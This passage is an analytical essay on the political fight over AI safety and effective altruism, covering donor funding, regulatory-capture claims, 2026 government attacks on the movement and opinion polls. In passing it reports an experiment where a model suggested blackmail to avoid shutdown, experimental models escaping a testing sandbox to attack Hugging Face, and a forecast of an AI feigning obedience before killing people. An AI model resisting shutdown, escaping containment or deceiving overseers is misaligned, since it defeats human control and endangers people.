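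In Sacks's account, a few rich effective altruists fund a large network of organisations that warn of a "Godlike" AI. The press spreads the warnings, and the frightened public then accepts regulation that only large AI companies can afford. Sacks called this "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

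Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports that Sacks's two main pieces of evidence were Nirit Weiss-Blatt's research on who funds AI safety groups and a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. Fortune (2026) reported that by January 2026 Sacks was warning that pessimism could make America lose the AI race.

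Some parts of this theory could be true and others false. The money could come from a few donors without having frightened anyone, and the public could be frightened without wanting rules that help large companies.

### What the billion dollars includes

*The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (Weiss-Blatt, 2026), a review of a documentary film, describes "a well-oiled machine" behind panic about AI. Weiss-Blatt first added up its funding in December 2023, from grants listed on funders' websites and in public databases. She counted half a billion dollars since 2014, mainly from Open Philanthropy, with contributions from Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, FTX and another effective altruist fund. She left out grants for work on more immediate problems, such as jobs, privacy and disinformation.

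Weiss-Blatt pointed out on X that two summaries of the funding, one of $500 million and one of $883 million, both omitted $665 million that the Future of Life Institute had obtained from a donation of cryptocurrency. With this money included, she put the totals at about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. By December 2024 her figure was $1.6 billion, including roughly $780 million from Open Philanthropy.

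The figures support her claim that the field depends on a few donors. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave more than four-fifths of the money, excluding the cryptocurrency. The figures are also out of date, since Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million for AI safety in 2025 and expected to give about $1 billion in 2026. An organisation that gets most of its budget from one funder has a reason not to displease that funder, so readers are right to want to know who funds it.

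But a large part of the $1.6 billion can't have paid for propaganda. About two-fifths of it is the $665 million in cryptocurrency that the Future of Life Institute received, which is not the amount it spent on AI. The Open Philanthropy figure includes grants for "Global Catastrophic Risks", a category that can include dangers other than AI. It also combines very different kinds of work, such as lobbying and research into the inner workings of neural networks.

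The amounts clearly spent on persuasion are much smaller. In an endnote, Weiss-Blatt lists $7.5 million from Open Philanthropy for Kurzgesagt, a YouTube channel that makes animated science videos, and $4.3 million for another channel, Rational Animations, together about 1.5% of the $780 million. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) estimates that Open Philanthropy gave about $15 million in 2024 to small organisations working on AI policy. That is a lot for a political cause, but far less than a billion dollars.

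Weiss-Blatt's map of the field contains hundreds of universities, nonprofits and blogs. She concludes that the movement is "top down" rather than grassroots. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes a newsletter about effective altruism, answered that the reality was "more fragmented and less sinister". A grant record shows that a donor paid an organisation. Showing that the donor also told it what to say would take letters, contracts or instructions, which Weiss-Blatt's method doesn't cover.

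The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Weiss-Blatt quotes, thought the donors had wasted the first half-billion dollars, whereas Sacks thought the money had been too effective. Pinker estimated that, at $5,000 a life, it could have saved 100,000 people from malaria.

### Why people distrust AI

The Chinese poll is weak evidence about the donors' influence. China and the United States differ in their press, politics and recent economic growth, any of which could affect how people feel about a new technology. To blame the donors, Sacks would need to show that Americans became more hostile to AI because of what the donors' groups told them.

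A better test is what people say worries them. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, from April 2026, reports a Seismic Foundation finding that the public ranked existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI, behind job losses and the effect on human relationships. Seismic is a group of marketing specialists who now work on AI safety, so it would presumably have preferred a different result. If a campaign about extinction had created the public's distrust, one would expect extinction to rank higher. Adelstein likewise told Roytburg that most people worried about cheating, bias and losing their jobs.

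The timing doesn't fit Sacks's theory very well either. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the donors spent most of the previous decade trying to persuade elite institutions to take the risk seriously. They were good at placing people in AI companies, universities and government, but they paid much less attention to the general public.

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute started a fund for online media about AI safety. It planned to spend $100,000 a month and had backed 30 projects by April 2026. The videos on the British nonprofit ControlAI's own channel had about 8,000 views in total over 2025 and 2026, but one video it paid somebody else to make had 1.6 million. Donors have also paid for journalism fellowships, which Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* calls an "influence operation". The article is angry and partisan, but newspapers should tell readers when a donor with a cause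 has paid for a reporter's position.

Some of the new videos also lend some support to Sacks's complaint about fearmongering. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, made one about an experiment in which an Anthropic model suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did poorly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in the company's paper. It then reached 10 million views. Weiss-Blatt complains that the documentary she reviewed describes the same experiment as though the model had learned to blackmail people by itself, when the researchers had tried hundreds of prompts to get that result.

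She has also caught safety advocates using statistics carelessly. In 2023 Tristan Harris, a well-known critic of social media, repeated the claim that half of more than 700 AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction. Weiss-Blatt found that only 162 of the 738 people surveyed had answered the version of the question that drew higher estimates, so "half" meant 81 people. The proportion may still be about right for everyone surveyed, but 81 answers are weak evidence about AI researchers in general.

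Donors have paid for frightening messages, some of them exaggerated, but the evidence that these messages made Americans distrust AI is weak. Safety advocates may have found an audience partly because people were already angry at AI companies. By spring 2026, Steve Bannon, Bernie Sanders, labour unions and a conservative think tank had backed a declaration on keeping humans in charge of AI, and few of them had any reason to follow effective altruists' instructions.

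### Who would gain from regulation

SB 1047 also fits poorly with the claim about regulatory capture. Its critics said that it would concentrate power in a few large companies, but most of those companies opposed it. Ball himself counts "Big Tech" among the bill's opponents. The bill would have applied only to developers that spent more than $100 million training a model or more than $10 million retraining one, and to companies that ran very large computing clusters. Most start-ups did none of these things, though some relied on free models from companies that the bill would have covered.

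The accusation is more plausible when critics aim it at a single company, Anthropic, which had promised to be more careful than its rivals. Strict rules might suit a company that already follows them, and Moskovitz and Tallinn had both invested in Anthropic. Their investments give them a financial interest to disclose, but don't show that they support regulation to make money, since both were funding work on AI risk before Anthropic existed.

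Sacks thinks the warnings lead to too much regulation, but critics on the opposite side of politics think they lead to too little. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that AI companies distract governments by flooding them with talk of future dangers. He compares the companies with cigarette makers, who answered evidence of harm by calling for more research. He works for AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns about the effects of automated systems. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) takes long-term risks seriously but objects to making superintelligence the centre of the debate while existing systems go unregulated. The same warnings could have both effects in different places, but in neither case does a company's interest in the result prove that its warnings are false.

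Opponents of regulation also have rich donors. Andreessen Horowitz managed $42 billion when it campaigned against SB 1047. By April 2026 there were several well-funded AI super PACs, political committees that may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Their backers included Meta, OpenAI and technology investors allied with Trump, and Sacks had recently launched one. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, these committees called AI safety advocates "doomers" and accused them of holding back American progress and promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic.

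These backers would profit directly if they kept regulation away. By Sacks's reasoning, the public should distrust what they pay for at least as much as Moskovitz's grants. Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for fairness and accountability in AI, blamed the money on both sides for polarising the subject. She said policymakers now either embraced "AI safety" or pushed back against it, when they should have been paying more attention to civil rights.

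### A bestselling title and the question of violence

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a case against superintelligence for a general audience. They expect superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it with anything like current methods, and they want governments to stop anyone from doing so.

Weiss-Blatt says that many reviewers found the book unconvincing and "unnecessarily dramatic sci-fi". One thought it was meant to make Yudkowsky look reasonable to people who buy books in airports, by leaving out his wilder opinions. That is hard to reconcile with Weiss-Blatt's own statement that the book proposes bombing laboratories. She opposes the book and chose which reviews to quote, so they can't show how most critics reacted. Hank Green, a popular science presenter on YouTube who interviewed one of the book's authors,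 leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone, but said he took the argument seriously.

The book soon came up in an argument about violence. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, industry figures including Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". An account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about the book.

Earlier, in November 2025, OpenAI had locked down its San Francisco offices because of threats from a co-founder of Stop AI, a small protest group. The group said he had assaulted another member and renounced nonviolence. It expelled him and warned the police and the AI companies. Weiss-Blatt wrote about the case that December, arguing that it is dangerous to tell unstable people that a company is about to murder everyone on Earth.

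The worry is reasonable, because someone who truly believes that a few engineers will kill eight billion people may come to see hurting the engineers as self-defence. This gives AI safety advocates a strong reason to condemn violence clearly and to avoid calling researchers murderers. Stop AI did condemn the violence, but it had called researchers murderers. The risk of violence isn't a reason to think that the advocates are wrong about AI, though. People have also committed violence in the name of animals and the environment, and we still judge claims about factory farming or the climate on the evidence. The case also doesn't fit the theory of a machine funded by rich donors, because Weiss-Blatt herself describes Stop AI as a poor volunteer group outside the network she had mapped.

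### The charge that the warnings backfired

In an essay published in Palladium magazine at the end of January 2025, Ben Landau-Taylor argued that AI safety advocates had mainly damaged their own cause. He knows the rationalist and effective altruist communities well but doubts that superintelligence is close. He apologised for the rudeness of "AI Doomers" but used it because no other short name was widely understood. He said opponents coined the term, though its earliest known uses about AI came from LessWrong readers who feared AI themselves.

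Landau-Taylor's main charge is that people who warned that AI would be immensely powerful inspired others to build it. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, met one of its founders at an event held by Yudkowsky's institute. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed the open letter that followed the Puerto Rico conference, and months later they helped found OpenAI. Anthropic's founders then left OpenAI because they wanted to make AI safely. In 2013 Landau-Taylor asked two leading rationalists, including the head of MIRI, whether their warnings might speed up AI in this way. He writes that both agreed this was entirely plausible, and that neither argued that the benefits would be greater.

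Much of the history supports him, though we can't know how much later AI would have arrived without these people. Google and other companies were already spending heavily on neural networks, and they knew without Yudkowsky's help that a machine that understood language would be valuable.

Landau-Taylor also attacks the idea of buying time. He argues that a delay helps only if the world will handle superintelligence better in 2032 than in 2027, and he thinks American institutions are getting worse. But this leaves out what alignment researchers would do with the extra years. If they need ten years to learn how to control a superintelligence and companies will build one in five, a delay of five years could be decisive even under a less competent government. He is more convincing when he says that advocates of delay can't agree on which policies would produce one.

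He predicted that if advocates convinced Washington that AI was the key to the future and too dangerous for private companies, the government would develop it for the military, as it had done with other powerful technologies, rather than halt it with regulation.

Some people who fear AI have made related criticisms. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who supported SB 1047, thought many of his allies were "too cozy with AI companies" and reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them. Ball and Weiss-Blatt both quote a criticism, made within the AI safety community, that the community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it keeps trying to gain money, secrets and positions of influence. Outsiders may well notice this behavior before the arguments about AI.

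### The administration's "AI doomer moment"

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company let only about 50 organisations use it. When Anthropic wanted to raise the number to 120, the White House, whose officials had mocked fears about AI, objected on security grounds.

By early May the administration was discussing an executive order to create a working group on AI oversight, according to a New York Times report that Platformer quotes. One possibility was a formal government review of new models before their release. Google, Microsoft and Musk's company xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models. The Commerce Department office that would test them was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the administration removed "safety" from its name. Howard Lutnick, the commerce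 secretary, said at the time that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

Casey Newton of Platformer called this the administration's "AI doomer moment". Newton, who disclosed that his fiancé worked at Anthropic, joked that Sacks's "Doomer Industrial Complex" now seemed to include a growing number of federal agencies and Trump's own officials. Trump had revoked Biden's order on safety testing, but his officials were now considering something very similar.

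They were worried that hackers or foreign governments would use models like Mythos to attack American computer systems, but they did not expect AI to cause human extinction. By then, a columnist could apply "doomer" to anyone who thought a powerful model needed testing. SB 1047 had included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure among its critical harms, and people who thought such dangers were imaginary had called the bill's supporters doomers too.

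Landau-Taylor's prediction also looked more plausible than it had a year earlier. The National Security Agency was already using Mythos to search for weaknesses in Microsoft's products, and some officials were trying to bring the model to the rest of the government. The government had not taken over AI research, but it wanted to use the dangerous model as well as guard against it.

The administration had only partly changed its position. It was still defending in court its decision to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which it made after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose. As late as April, Trump's officials were pressing Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon their AI safety bills, according to an Axios report that Platformer cites.

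## September to December 2026: the US government attacks effective altruism by name

In the spring, Trump's officials had worried about hackers using powerful AI models. In September, the public argument moved to human extinction after a researcher leaving Anthropic described what people at the leading companies believed about their work.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. He wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Two days later the post had more than 150 million views, as Forlini reported in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (2026).

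Evan Hubinger of Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon and gave his own estimate of more than 10% within a decade. Axios described an online panic in which millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely estimate the chance of extinction. Prominent people in the field had been giving such estimates for years, and Musk's had been as high as 20%.

Coxon had said little about how likely a catastrophe was, since someone who believes that AI "could" kill everyone might put the chance at 1% or at 90%. Hubinger gave a number, and because he still worked at Anthropic, his reply was also good evidence that Coxon hadn't invented the belief.

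Coxon gave much less support for his claim that the companies were behaving irresponsibly. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News pointed out that he had revealed nothing new about either company's conduct. Forlini agreed that he should have offered documents or specific incidents. But she respected him for giving up his Anthropic shares when the company was about to sell stock to the public, since nobody could accuse him of profiting from the race he condemned.

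Earlier warnings, some from far more eminent people, had not spread as widely. Forlini thought the public was readier to listen because OpenAI had recently reported that some of its experimental models had escaped from a secure testing environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face. People were also already angry about data centres and worried about their jobs. According to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026), David Sacks and his fellow podcast hosts suggested instead that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" connected with the coming midterm elections. That theory is largely unnecessary, because the models really had attacked Hugging Face.

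### Trump's posts of 14 September

On Saturday 12 September Dario Amodei called on the leading AI companies to slow down together. Sam Altman and Elon Musk soon supported him. Trump, who was visiting Ireland, said people who wanted a slowdown were a negative force, and on Monday 14 September he posted about it six times on his own network, Truth Social.

He wrote "I am the Hoax Buster" and described as a hoax the idea that AI would "take over, consume, and destroy the World". He called it wilder than the investigation into his links with Russia or what he called the "Global Warming Scam". RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) also quotes him as saying that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, called their opponents traitors, and accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel".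 The same day he phoned a technology conference in Los Angeles and told the audience over a speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over".

Trump also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Sacks had already explained such calls by arguing that strict rules would protect large AI companies from smaller rivals. The two men's predictions conflict, because rules that bankrupted Anthropic would not protect it from competitors.

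Trump's more practical objection was that the United States would lose its lead over China if it slowed down. He wrote that President Xi Jinping had "just announced" that China would do nothing to hinder AI. *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026) noted that Trump didn't say where Xi had announced this. One day earlier, China's minister of state security had published an article warning that AI endangered the country's security. But the minister feared that foreign powers would use AI against China, which is as much a reason for China to speed up as to slow down.

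### Which officials named the movement

Trump does not appear to have named effective altruism himself. In the passages that RTL Today, Basu and Stan quote, he attacks the fear of AI, the people who spread it and Amodei personally. Vice President Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson backed him.

The attacks by name came mostly from the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War. By 15 September the account of its chief technology officer had posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", followed by a promise that the country would remain "AI DOMINANT". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told Fox News that the movement and the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian", according to Scribner. In *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, Gold (2026) reported that the administration was casting effective altruists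 as the enemy in a wider online campaign. Sacks named organisations linked to the movement as part of what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex".

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, accused effective altruism of "sanctimonious rhetoric" used to "strong arm the United States military into submission". Nolan and Forlini quote him alongside the September attacks but give no date. His words fit the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic at the start of the year much better than they fit a debate about extinction, so he probably named the movement months before the slogan appeared.

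### The quarrel over military use

That quarrel began in January, when the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to remove restrictions on how the armed forces could use its model Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. Techdirt's *Anthropic’s Statement To The ‘Department Of War’ Reads Like A Hostage Note* (2026) reports that the company also didn't want its AI deciding to kill people without human oversight, and that Hegseth responded by declaring Anthropic a "supply chain risk".

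Neither restriction depends on effective altruism. A person can oppose automated killing or mass surveillance without holding any view on extinction, future generations or how to give to charity. Hegseth blamed the movement, which turned an argument about two uses of AI into one about the beliefs of the people who ran the company.

On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ordered the government to remove the designation. According to a CNN report quoted in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026), she accepted that the military should have wide freedom to choose its suppliers, but found that it had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids, and had given the company no proper hearing beforehand. *Anthropic’s Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims* (Calvert, 2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute,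 a right-leaning think tank, uses the case to criticise officials who make flimsy claims about national security and insult companies on social media.

The Pentagon posted its slogan less than three weeks after this defeat. Soon after, on 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

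### Why the movement was a useful target

Effective altruism was also a convenient opponent. Most of its members are young, white, male, highly educated and left of centre, and Nolan and Forlini add that some have argued for open borders or called gender a social construct. Many voters had never heard of the movement, so its opponents could be the first to describe it to them.

In the week of 21 September, a memo by an outside political adviser to Trump began circulating in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy and described it in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*. The memo portrayed effective altruism as a cultish fringe that had "built the AI-doom pipeline", and accused the movement of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" and hypothetical future people over the living. It also brought up abortion, veganism, civil rights for "digital minds"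 and Sam Bankman-Fried.

Some of this has a basis in fact. Effective altruists do argue about whether shrimp can suffer, and some longtermists do think that effects on future people matter most. But "foreigners over citizens" is wrong, because under MacAskill's definition a foreigner's wellbeing counts as much as a citizen's. Members send money abroad because they think a dollar achieves more in a poor country, and they would spend it at home if it did more good there.

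The memo called the movement's ties to Anthropic "the Anthropic knot" and listed Dario Amodei among the people who had built the movement's network. This exaggerates his role, since other people founded GiveWell, Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours. Anthropic's leaders have played the connection down. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she didn't identify with the term "effective altruism", although her husband, Holden Karnofsky, had co-founded GiveWell and led Open Philanthropy. Amanda Askell, a philosopher who works on Claude's character, said effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) describes Dario Amodei as a key figure in the movement's early days who now denies any link. Anthropic's leaders could honestly reject the label, but they did share worries, friends and funders with the movement.

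Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis had also asked for a slowdown, but Trump's allies concentrated on Amodei. Curi and Caputo's sources said his politics made him an easy target. Many people around the president thought Anthropic employed too many liberals, and officials had earlier advised against a meeting with Trump because, as one of them put it, "Dario's a little too weird".

People outside the right also disliked the movement. One Democratic donor, who had invested in an AI company, told Curi and Caputo that what effective altruists believed was crazy and dangerous. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argued from the left that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced the movement because it justified their hoarding of wealth. Four days after Trump's posts, Émile Torres called the movement "a dangerous cult". These critics did not want to help Trump free AI companies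 from regulation, but they described the movement in terms similar to the memo's.

### The Politico poll

While Trump was calling the danger a hoax, the polling company Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults about it online for Politico, from 13 to 15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a "significant" risk and 26% a moderate one, for a total of 63%. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none, according to *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026). The margin of error was 2.2 percentage points for the whole sample and larger for subgroups.

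One respondent may have meant a one-in-20 chance by "moderate", and another a one-in-three chance. Even so, about a sixth of the public chose an answer that sounds more pessimistic than Hubinger's estimate.

Among Trump's 2024 voters, 60% saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 70% of Kamala Harris's. This may be another reason to attack effective altruism rather than the fear of AI itself. Ridiculing that fear would insult most of Trump's voters, but hardly any of them belong to the movement.

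Nolan and Forlini cited the 63% when they wrote that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the administration began its campaign. A single poll, with no earlier figure for comparison, can't show that opinion had changed, let alone that the campaign changed it. Public First began its interviews the day before Trump's posts and finished them the day after, when many people had not yet heard of the Pentagon's slogan. The interviews also came soon after the Hugging Face attack, Coxon's post and Amodei's appeal, any of which could have frightened respondents more than a slogan about Americanism. A proper test would show the slogan to a randomly chosen group, then ask them and a group who hadn't been shown it the same question about AI.

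Later polls confirm that people were worried but don't solve this problem. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on interviews from 18 to 21 September, found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious. That gap is more than twice the one between Harris's and Trump's voters in the Politico poll. Republicans may have been starting to follow the president, which would be a success for his campaign, but the two companies asked different questions and grouped people differently.

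*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported in October that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly, and that 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. About eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, which was Trump's main argument against slowing down.

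In the spring, the Seismic Foundation had found that extinction ranked last among the public's worries about AI. This is compatible with the Politico result, because a truck driver can think the risk of extinction is moderate and still worry more about losing his job to a self-driving truck. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll from the end of September, found that 73% of respondents were concerned about a threat to human survival. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others.

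About half of Politico's respondents thought that AI leaders meant what they said about extinction. About a quarter thought the leaders talked about it to make their products sound powerful, a suspicion that many of the industry's critics on the left share.

### Members who blamed a loud minority

Some effective altruists answered the administration by pointing to the movement's other work. Peter Singer wrote in October that donors had directed $1.4 billion to charities expected to save more than 340,000 lives, or about $4,100 per life. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (Singer, 2026), he added that most people who know the movement's principles support it. This is not very surprising, since people who like an idea are more likely to learn about it.

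Abi Olvera, who was a diplomat in West Africa when she went to her first effective altruism conference in 2017, argues in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (Olvera, 2026) that the public is judging the whole movement by its loudest minority. She says the wing of AI safety behind *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* thinks AI is more than 50% likely to kill everyone, and she points out that MacAskill found the book disappointing. Most people she knows in the field do less dramatic work on computer chips, cybersecurity and how models fail, and many would rather not be called AI safety people.

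People can alarm the public without holding the most extreme view, and Olvera may well be right that few effective altruists hold it. Hubinger said only that the risk was more than 10%, and his figure did much to spread the alarm in September.

Concern about AI in general is widespread among the movement's leaders. Mjreard reports a growing sense that, for the most prominent organisations, making AGI go well is "functionally all that matters". In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill (2025) urged the movement to take on the whole transition to a society with AGI, including the welfare of AI systems and the concentration of power. Coefficient Giving expected to spend about $1 billion on AI safety in 2026 alone, more than two-thirds of the $1.4 billion that Singer cites for saving lives. It is therefore correct to say that much of the movement's money and leadership now puts AI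 first, even if many of its members joined to buy bed nets.

Olvera also suspects that many people in the most pessimistic wing privately think the risk is smaller than they say, and express certainty to make others act. If so, they are misleading the public about their most important claim. But she bases this suspicion on her own conversations, which readers can't check.

### Critics who said it was too close to the companies

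The Pentagon accused effective altruists of trying to hold AI companies back. Williams (2026) makes nearly the opposite accusation in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, published in the magazine AI Frontiers on 19 November. He argues that the movement has grown too close to the companies, and too open to handing the future over to AI, to lead the resistance, and he wants humanists to lead it instead.

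The ties are not in dispute. Moskovitz and Tallinn invested in Anthropic, and Karnofsky works there. Axios reported in September that Anthropic's sale of shares could value the company at $2 trillion. *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026) predicted that the sale would send billions of dollars to the movement, and Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) complained that more and more of the movement's money was already going to other effective altruists.

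A conflict of interest could affect a group's judgment even if nobody bribes it. Suppose a small AI safety group gets $6 million a year from donors whose wealth is mostly in Anthropic shares. Its staff are considering whether to campaign for a two-year pause in developing the most advanced AI, and such a pause would halve the value of the shares. If donations fell in proportion, the group would lose $3 million a year and might have to dismiss half its staff. The donors may never mention this, and the staff may sincerely conclude that a pause is unrealistic, but the staff would be wise to ask someone with no stake in the answer.

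People who favour working inside the companies can reply that insiders made the warnings of September credible. The public listened to Coxon because he had helped to build the models, and to Hubinger because he was still at Anthropic. When Amodei asked for a slowdown, Altman and Musk answered within days, which no outside campaigner had achieved. Yet persuading rivals to agree in principle is much easier than stopping. A joint slowdown would also hurt Anthropic less than slowing down alone, because no competitor could overtake it. Williams has the stronger argument until a company gives up something valuable for safety when its rivals don't.

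His charge about handing over the future is harder to assess. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, has argued in the same magazine that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to create it. Bostrom's largest estimates of future lives did include minds running on computers, so the idea is familiar to the movement. But a person can hope for happy digital minds without being willing to sacrifice humanity for them, and many effective altruists work on AI because they fear losing control to it.

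### Pinker on AI safety and AI doom

The psychologist Steven Pinker had been arguing with AI safety advocates since his book *Enlightenment Now* appeared in 2018. In the autumn of 2026, Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate with money at stake. Pinker thinks competitive debates are a poor way to find the truth, so he declined and replied in writing. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) distinguishes AI safety from AI doom. It begins with "AI 2027", a forecast Alexander co-wrote in which a superintelligent AI pretends to be obedient and then, in one of the endings, kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030.

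He had explained the reasoning behind this distinction in *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019). There he accuses people who fear AI of imagining a powerful technology without obvious safeguards and then announcing that it needs them. He points out that even his food processor has a safety guard. He also writes that no engineer would build a machine with the single goal of making paperclips, just as nobody builds any complex technology to achieve one thing at any cost.

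Pinker is right that a story about a careless engineer doesn't show that real engineers will be careless. But the manufacturer of a food processor knows where the blade is and can test whether the guard covers it. Alignment researchers say they don't yet know how to build an equivalent guard for a superintelligence, or how to check that it works. The models that attacked Hugging Face had a safeguard, a secure testing environment, and they got out of it. But OpenAI noticed, reported the incident and could learn from it, which is how Pinker expects engineering to make AI safer. The incident is evidence that safeguards can fail, but we can't infer from it whether anyone could still fix the problem if the safeguards on a much more capable system failed.

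Pinker's other main objection is that predictions of doom depend on a long series of doubtful assumptions. *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes him on a "chain of abstract reasoning" that he considered a bad habit of effective altruists and rationalists since they moved on from malaria. How much the number of steps matters depends on how likely each one is. If a catastrophe requires five things to happen and each has a 30% chance given the ones before it, the total probability is about one in 400. If each has a 70% chance, the total is about 17%, close to the lower of Alexander's two figures, one in five and one in three. To refute the conclusion, Pinker therefore has to show that several of the assumptions are unlikely and that no other route leads to the same result.

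The two sides may be closer in practice than they sound. *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?* (2018) argued that Pinker's views and those of safety researchers should not be so far apart, and that a small number of people working on alignment could hardly do much harm. The second point is much weaker now, because the field is no longer small and influences governments. The first still holds for research, since Pinker and Alexander can both want engineers to build good safeguards while disagreeing completely about what happens if the engineers fail.

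### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November Pinker and some of the people he criticises signed a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety. It called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also objected to Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitment to pause on its own if necessary. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signers ranged from AI safety researchers to accelerationists. They included Judea Pearl, a Turing Award winner, and Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. By 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

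The signers need not have agreed about much else. Someone who believes Anthropic's warnings could sign because the company was building the technology anyway, while someone who thinks the warnings are hype could sign because the company was spreading them. Still, the statement fits poorly with the White House memo, which had treated effective altruism, AI safety and Anthropic as parts of one network. Open Philanthropy had given the Center for AI Safety nearly $10 million, and the center was now campaigning against Anthropic, the company the memo put in the middle of that network, shortly before Anthropic's shares went on sale.

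Trump had softened his language on AI risk by then. On 4 October he announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the country far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management. But he still rejected the strict rules that most AI safety advocates wanted, and said that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

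## How well the label fits the people it is applied to

Calling someone a "doomer" usually implies that they expect a catastrophe, and often that they have given up. Surveys can test the first claim, but what people do with their money and careers is better evidence about the second.

### What AI safety leaders believe

In February 2026 the organisers of a Centre for Effective Altruism summit for leaders in existential risk asked attendees to estimate the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The 59 people who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%.

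These people had mostly chosen careers in preventing such a catastrophe, and one critic complained that the organisers had invited them largely from a single circle. The figures are therefore a poor guide to expert opinion, but a fairly good guide to the beliefs of the people critics have in mind. Even this group found the question hard to interpret, because it didn't mention AI and so could also cover a nuclear war. One attendee put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which might not make the future bad.

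An older survey of 44 people working on AI risk had similar results. According to *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, their median answers to two questions were 20% and 30%, and their mean answers were about 30% and 40%. One reader in the survey's EA Forum discussion had correctly predicted that staff of MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, would give much higher estimates than everyone else.

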